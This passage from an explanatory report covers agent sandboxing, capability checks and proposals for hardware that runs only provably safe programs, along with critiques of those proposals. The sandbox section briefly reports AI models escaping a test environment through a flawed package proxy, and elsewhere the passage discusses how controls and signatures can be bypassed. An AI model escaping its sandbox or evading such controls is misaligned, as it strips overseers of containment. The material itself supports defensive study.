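Eisenach and colleagues conclude that the limited tools can do about two thirds of what the shell can. The comparison is less favourable when individual attempts are counted, with 18 successes for the limited tools and 34 for the shell. The gap between the last two rows has other causes: L3M was untuned, and Claude Code's shell could reach the network. Eisenach and colleagues didn't test attacks.

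*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) checks whether an agent may perform an operation on a resource, and adds a second check on whether the data involved may go to the recipient. An operation can also require data from a trusted source, much like a CaMeL rule against paying account numbers found in emails.

In 33 scripted tasks, none of the 119 recorded effects was unauthorised, whereas 20 of 29 were unauthorised when a simple wrapper around the tools was used instead. No AI model chose the actions in these tests, and the wrapper was deliberately basic, so the results mainly confirm that the checks work as designed. Zhang makes no claim about speed and says the system is not a substitute for a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel.

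### Virtual machines and WebAssembly

Most agent code runs in simpler environments. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes the typical sandbox as an Ubuntu system in a Docker container. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Small, quick-starting virtual machines called microVMs, such as *SideKernel* (2026) for Apple computers, are now available for coding agents.

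*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) also lists WebAssembly as a way to run untrusted agent code. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that began in web browsers. Each program gets its own block of memory and can reach files or the network only through functions that the host provides. These functions work much like capabilities.

| Method | What it confines | What existing code needs |
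|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system and its programs | Usually no changes |
| WebAssembly | A program or plug-in | Compiling for WebAssembly |
| CHERI | Parts of a program, down to single buffers | Usually recompiling, sometimes repairs |
| L3M or Agent libOS | An agent's use of files, tools and services | Tools adapted to the system |

A virtual machine that contains only the sales file and has no network connection would be enough for the sales script, and the company could set one up today. CHERI can switch between compartments much faster, but this rarely matters to an agent that waits seconds for its model to choose the next step.

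CHERI may be more useful for protecting the gate's own software. A gate has to read requests that an attacker may have written, often while it has access to passwords or keys. Alhindi cites a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in its only exit, a proxy for downloading software packages. CHERI would help against such a flaw if it were a memory bug, but not if the proxy's rules were wrong.

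## Proposals for chips that refuse unproved programs

A gateway can withhold a payment key from the company's own agent, but it cannot control an AI system running on someone else's computer. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed putting the gate in the chip, so that powerful processors everywhere would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeys rules society has agreed on.

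The idea grew out of a more modest one in Omohundro's *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), which suggested that early autonomous systems should provably run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down reliably under specified conditions. It also suggested that they limit their self-improvement so that these constraints last. Omohundro warned that "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on", and that a system motivated to escape would look for situations in which the model is wrong. He also thought physical devices could be constrained only probabilistically, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory.

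The 2023 paper makes a stronger claim in its subtitle, that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

### The parts of the proposal

A provably compliant system is any hardware, software or social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification. Proof-carrying code is the software kind, which Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend from type safety to much richer rules. Provably compliant hardware is a physical device that obeys a "provable contract", a set of conditions that secure hardware checks before the device acts. The contract might require a proof about a program, or it might accept a digital signature. Meta-contracts set the rules for changing other contracts, such as a voting procedure.

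The checker can be small. Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for the Metamath proof system that takes 300 lines of Python, and they suggest that an operating system could record which programs had passed so that it checked each one only once. But those 300 lines cover only the logic. Like the Sparc checker of Appel and colleagues, a chip would also need a formal description of its own instructions and of the rules that programs must obey.

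They don't expect anyone to prove much about large neural networks, which they consider too messy. Instead, an AI would discover a useful method, and the same AI or another one would rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They concede that this rewriting might not be possible until AGI exists, which may be too late. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge as code, but he offers no test of this.

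Bayesian Investor's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a generally favourable review, points out that a network must be trained before anyone can extract code from it, and training means running an unproved network on powerful chips. A chip that strictly followed the rule would refuse to run it. Training could be allowed if someone proved that the training software lets nothing escape except through the checker, but that proof would cover only containment, not the network's behaviour. The strict rule would also stop nearly all of today's leading AI products from running, since they are neural networks.

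### A biological attack, stage by stage

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the proposal with a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, spread it with drones and publicise the attack with automated accounts. A machine would require a proof at each stage.

| Machine | What it would demand | What the proof depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Biological design AI | The design is safe for people | A model of how human bodies react |
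| Data-centre GPU | The program is certified safe | An agreed definition of a safe program |
| Chip factory | New GPUs contain the checks | A match between each chip and its design |
| DNA synthesis machine | The order is safe to make | Biology, or a list of approved sequences |
| Drone | The flight is safe | A model of the drone, its load and its surroundings |
| Social media site | The account belongs to a person | A reliable way to establish identity |

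One strength of the plan is that the checks don't all have to be perfect. The attackers need every stage to work, so one effective check could stop them. But only the GPU and factory checks mainly concern computers, where formal proof has a record of success.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is necessary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, anything true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a way to violate any safety property that has no proof.

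This is correct for an exact description of a finite machine, since a proof could in principle list every state the machine can reach. However, one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so a true property may have no proof that anyone could find or store. The chip would then refuse a safe program, much as the eBPF verifier does. The theorem also does not cover a chip that differs from its description.

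### What chips check today

Secure boot already makes a machine refuse software that lacks a valid digital signature. Fixed code in the processor checks the signature on the first program to load, that program checks the signature on the next, and the machine stops if a check fails. Code signing extends the same check to applications. An iPhone, for example, ordinarily runs only software with a signature that Apple accepts.

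Like any signature, these checks establish only who approved the software. If a thief used the company's signing key to sign a copy of its payment program with the payee check removed, the machine would still run that copy. A chip that required a proof would reject it if the policy covered payees. No AI chip on sale appears to require such a proof.

Other proposals require less of the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro also list GPUs that work only in permitted places, programs that expire, and a "crypto drip", in which a chip stops unless it keeps receiving digital tokens from a regulator. Researchers usually call such features hardware-enabled guarantees. In 2025 James Petrie and colleagues proposed a flexible version, in which a separate processor monitors the AI chip and applies rules that can be updated. Both sit inside a tamper-resistant enclosure.

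Some of the parts exist. Confidential GPUs can attest to their state, and the security modules that banks use to protect keys can erase those keys when sensors detect tampering. The monitoring processor in the flexible design was a proposal, and it would need secure links to the chip's memory and to other GPUs before it could reliably detect what a large training run was doing.

The nearest large research effort is broader than chips. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a similar aim. EA Crux Project, an undated wiki, reports that Dalrymple directs the programme and that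 £59 million has been committed to it over three to five years.

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* lists ARIA, LawZero and Atlas Computing among the organisations in this field and estimates that 10 to 100 people work in it full-time. One of these organisations' goals is a gatekeeper that stands between users and a dangerous AI and lets through only provably safe actions. It would be software, closer to the Airlock of Ciliberto and colleagues than to a chip that rejects programs. The budget and staff estimates don't measure how much of such a gatekeeper works.

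### Can anyone model the harm?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the harms that matter happen in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain design errors in its onboard computer system, but their proofs did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

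Biology is much harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly compares the DNA proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

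The inputs would also be missing. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would still show only one person at one moment.

Omohundro answered in the discussion beneath the post that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system. He gave the example of an oscillator, such as a weight on an ideal spring. If m is its mass, k the stiffness of the spring, x the distance from the resting point and v the speed, then the energy

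E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The first term can't be negative, so ½kx² ≤ E, and therefore

|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

at every future moment. This needs no simulation and no exact starting position, only an upper limit on the energy.

The reply shows that Dickson's general demand was too strong, since engineers can often prove a limit without predicting everything. But the spring has a simple quantity that stays constant, and nobody knows of a comparable one for a virus in a human body. A real spring can also break, and then the equation no longer describes it.

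### Proving a narrower property

Omohundro's better reply was to change what had to be proved. He wrote that small DNA synthesis machines are sold with no control over what they make, although the sequences of very dangerous viruses are public. He proposed that each machine accept only sequences that a governing body had signed as safe. The proof would then have to show that the machine's electronics never start without a valid signature.

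Another commenter made a related complaint, that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one being made. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples such as synthesisers that can't make certain listed pathogens, a goal that doesn't require a theory of all possible harm.

This makes the DNA machine a largely workable engineering project, but it gives up the most striking part of the original plan. The governing body now uses ordinary expert judgement to decide whether a sequence is safe, and the machine enforces that decision. This is code signing for DNA, with a proof that nobody can bypass the signature check. It would be well worth having, but the machine would still make a harmful sequence if the experts approved it.

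Omohundro also cited bridge design as an area where rules already work. Engineers follow detailed rules and bridges rarely fall down, so one could write the rules in Lean and require a proof that a new design obeys them. A commenter replied that the rules work because designers want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still fails.

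The commenter has the stronger case, and the point resembles Omohundro's own 2013 warning about systems that exploit errors in a model. Omohundro agreed that present engineering rules wouldn't withstand powerful adversaries. He wants new rules with proofs against a stated class of attackers, but somebody would first have to describe what those attackers can do.

One commenter who supports proof-carrying code thought it realistic to prove that a program resists attack. It's much harder to prove that a program can't harm other systems. A series of ordinary-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and the checker doesn't have a model of every database on the internet. The practical answer is to restrict which machines the program can contact, because one can prove that the restriction holds without knowing what those machines would do.

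### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even a perfect proof covers only a machine's design. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the DNA machine on the bench matches that design, with no hidden circuit or manufacturing defect. A person using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive, continuing inspections, which AI companies would probably resist.

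Attestation lets the user check the software, but the user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a backdoor that researchers built from a single hidden capacitor. A rarely used instruction slowly charged the capacitor until the backdoor opened. A proof about the chip's logical design wouldn't cover that capacitor.

In reply, Omohundro proposed controlling the hardware throughout its life, with records of how each part was made, sensors that detect tampering and keys that erase themselves. This is sensible, but the crucial proof, that a device would detect every physically possible attack, is still missing. The 2023 paper lists it as a problem for future research. The paper names Intel's SGX as an example of existing secure hardware, and researchers have since extracted SGX's attestation keys. Keys that erase themselves also give vandals an easy way to disable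 a machine.

A bet between supporters and critics is a small test of the physical claim. *Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, suggested designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 that by the end of 2026 nobody would have produced such a design and made at least three working copies. The person who took the other side later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project seemed to have started. The absence of a project could reflect a lack of effort as much as difficulty. But even for a lock, which is far simpler than a drone, it is awkward to define "picking" precisely enough to cover every tool an attacker might invent.

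### What cheaper proofs have changed

When Dickson wrote, hardly anyone could afford large proofs. Omohundro replied that experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as human PhDs by 2026, and that this would make many safety applications possible. The timing was about right. AI agents have since written most of the proof about the xv6 operating system.

That progress removes much of the objection about effort and makes the proposal for computing hardware more plausible than it was in 2023. A chip's secure-boot code or a DNA machine's signature check is far smaller than xv6. However, Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proving. He doubted that it would help enough with modelling and measurement before superintelligence arrived, and easier proofs don't resolve that doubt.

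The xv6 project supports him on this point. Its model had to cover only a computer, which people had designed and documented, yet tests still found errors in the model. AI can help find and repair such errors when a test takes seconds, but testing a model of how a new virus affects people is slow, and some of the tests are unacceptable.

Better provers haven't quickly produced secure infrastructure either. Goldhaber and Omohundro sketched a hopeful scenario in which a specialised AI model appeared in 2025, organisations fed it their old code, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappeared. In late 2026, attackers are still finding many vulnerabilities. Even when a prover supplies the proof, organisations still have to write specifications, replace working systems and sometimes buy new hardware.

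### Who writes the rules

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their system to drug regulation, in which a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a medicine. Society would agree on safety standards for AI, and all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to enforce them automatically.

The comparison with drug regulation leaves out challenges and exceptions. A company can challenge a drug regulator in court, and a doctor may be able to use an unapproved treatment in an emergency. A chip that can't run a forbidden program allows only the exceptions somebody built into it. Many PCs let their owner switch off secure boot or add new keys, but a chip meant to stop its owner from misusing AI couldn't allow that.

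Whoever issued the tokens for a crypto drip could shut down every system that depended on them. This power is meant for emergencies, but a government could also use it to disable its opponents' computers, or a leading AI company could use it to keep out competitors. Anyone who stole the issuing keys would gain the same power. A proof that the chips obeyed the rules would not show whether the rules were fair.

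Meta-contracts could divide this power, for example by requiring several countries to approve any change. That seems better than giving one body the keys, but it makes mistakes slower to correct. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that technical safety work won't suffice if the first company to build superintelligence can take control of its government.

Reasonable people would also disagree about the rules. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's projects, Hatfield-Dodds asked how a specification for a biology laboratory could block dangerous results without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing engineered pandemics. Much defensive research uses the same materials and methods as an attack.

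### The chips that don't check

The rules also have to reach almost every powerful chip. GPUs that companies have already bought don't contain a proof checker, and people can run freely available models on them. Omohundro himself noted in 2024 that a model with 8 billion parameters could run on a $90 Raspberry Pi. Such a model is much less dangerous than a frontier system, but a rule for new data-centre chips wouldn't stop anyone from running it.

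Any country or company that stayed outside the system could also move faster. Hatfield-Dodds argues that replacing generally capable AI with formally verified tools would be uncompetitive. Bayesian Investor gave the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing AI risk if the world coordinated to require it, but found it hard to see how that would happen. Bayesian Investor also guessed that AI progress might pause for one to ten years if insurers demanded safety proofs for advanced GPUs, and that the pause might end because enforcement failed.

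Omohundro accepted that the transition is the most dangerous period. The peaceful future he described requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he had no worked-out answer to AI systems that hide outside it.

An owner can protect a particular machine without worldwide agreement. A bank can require proofs for the code on its payment servers whatever its competitors do, and a laboratory can buy a synthesiser that checks signatures. The bank gets most of the benefit immediately, because an attacker who wants its money has to go through its servers. The synthesiser protects the public much less, because someone who wants a forbidden sequence can look for a machine that doesn't check.
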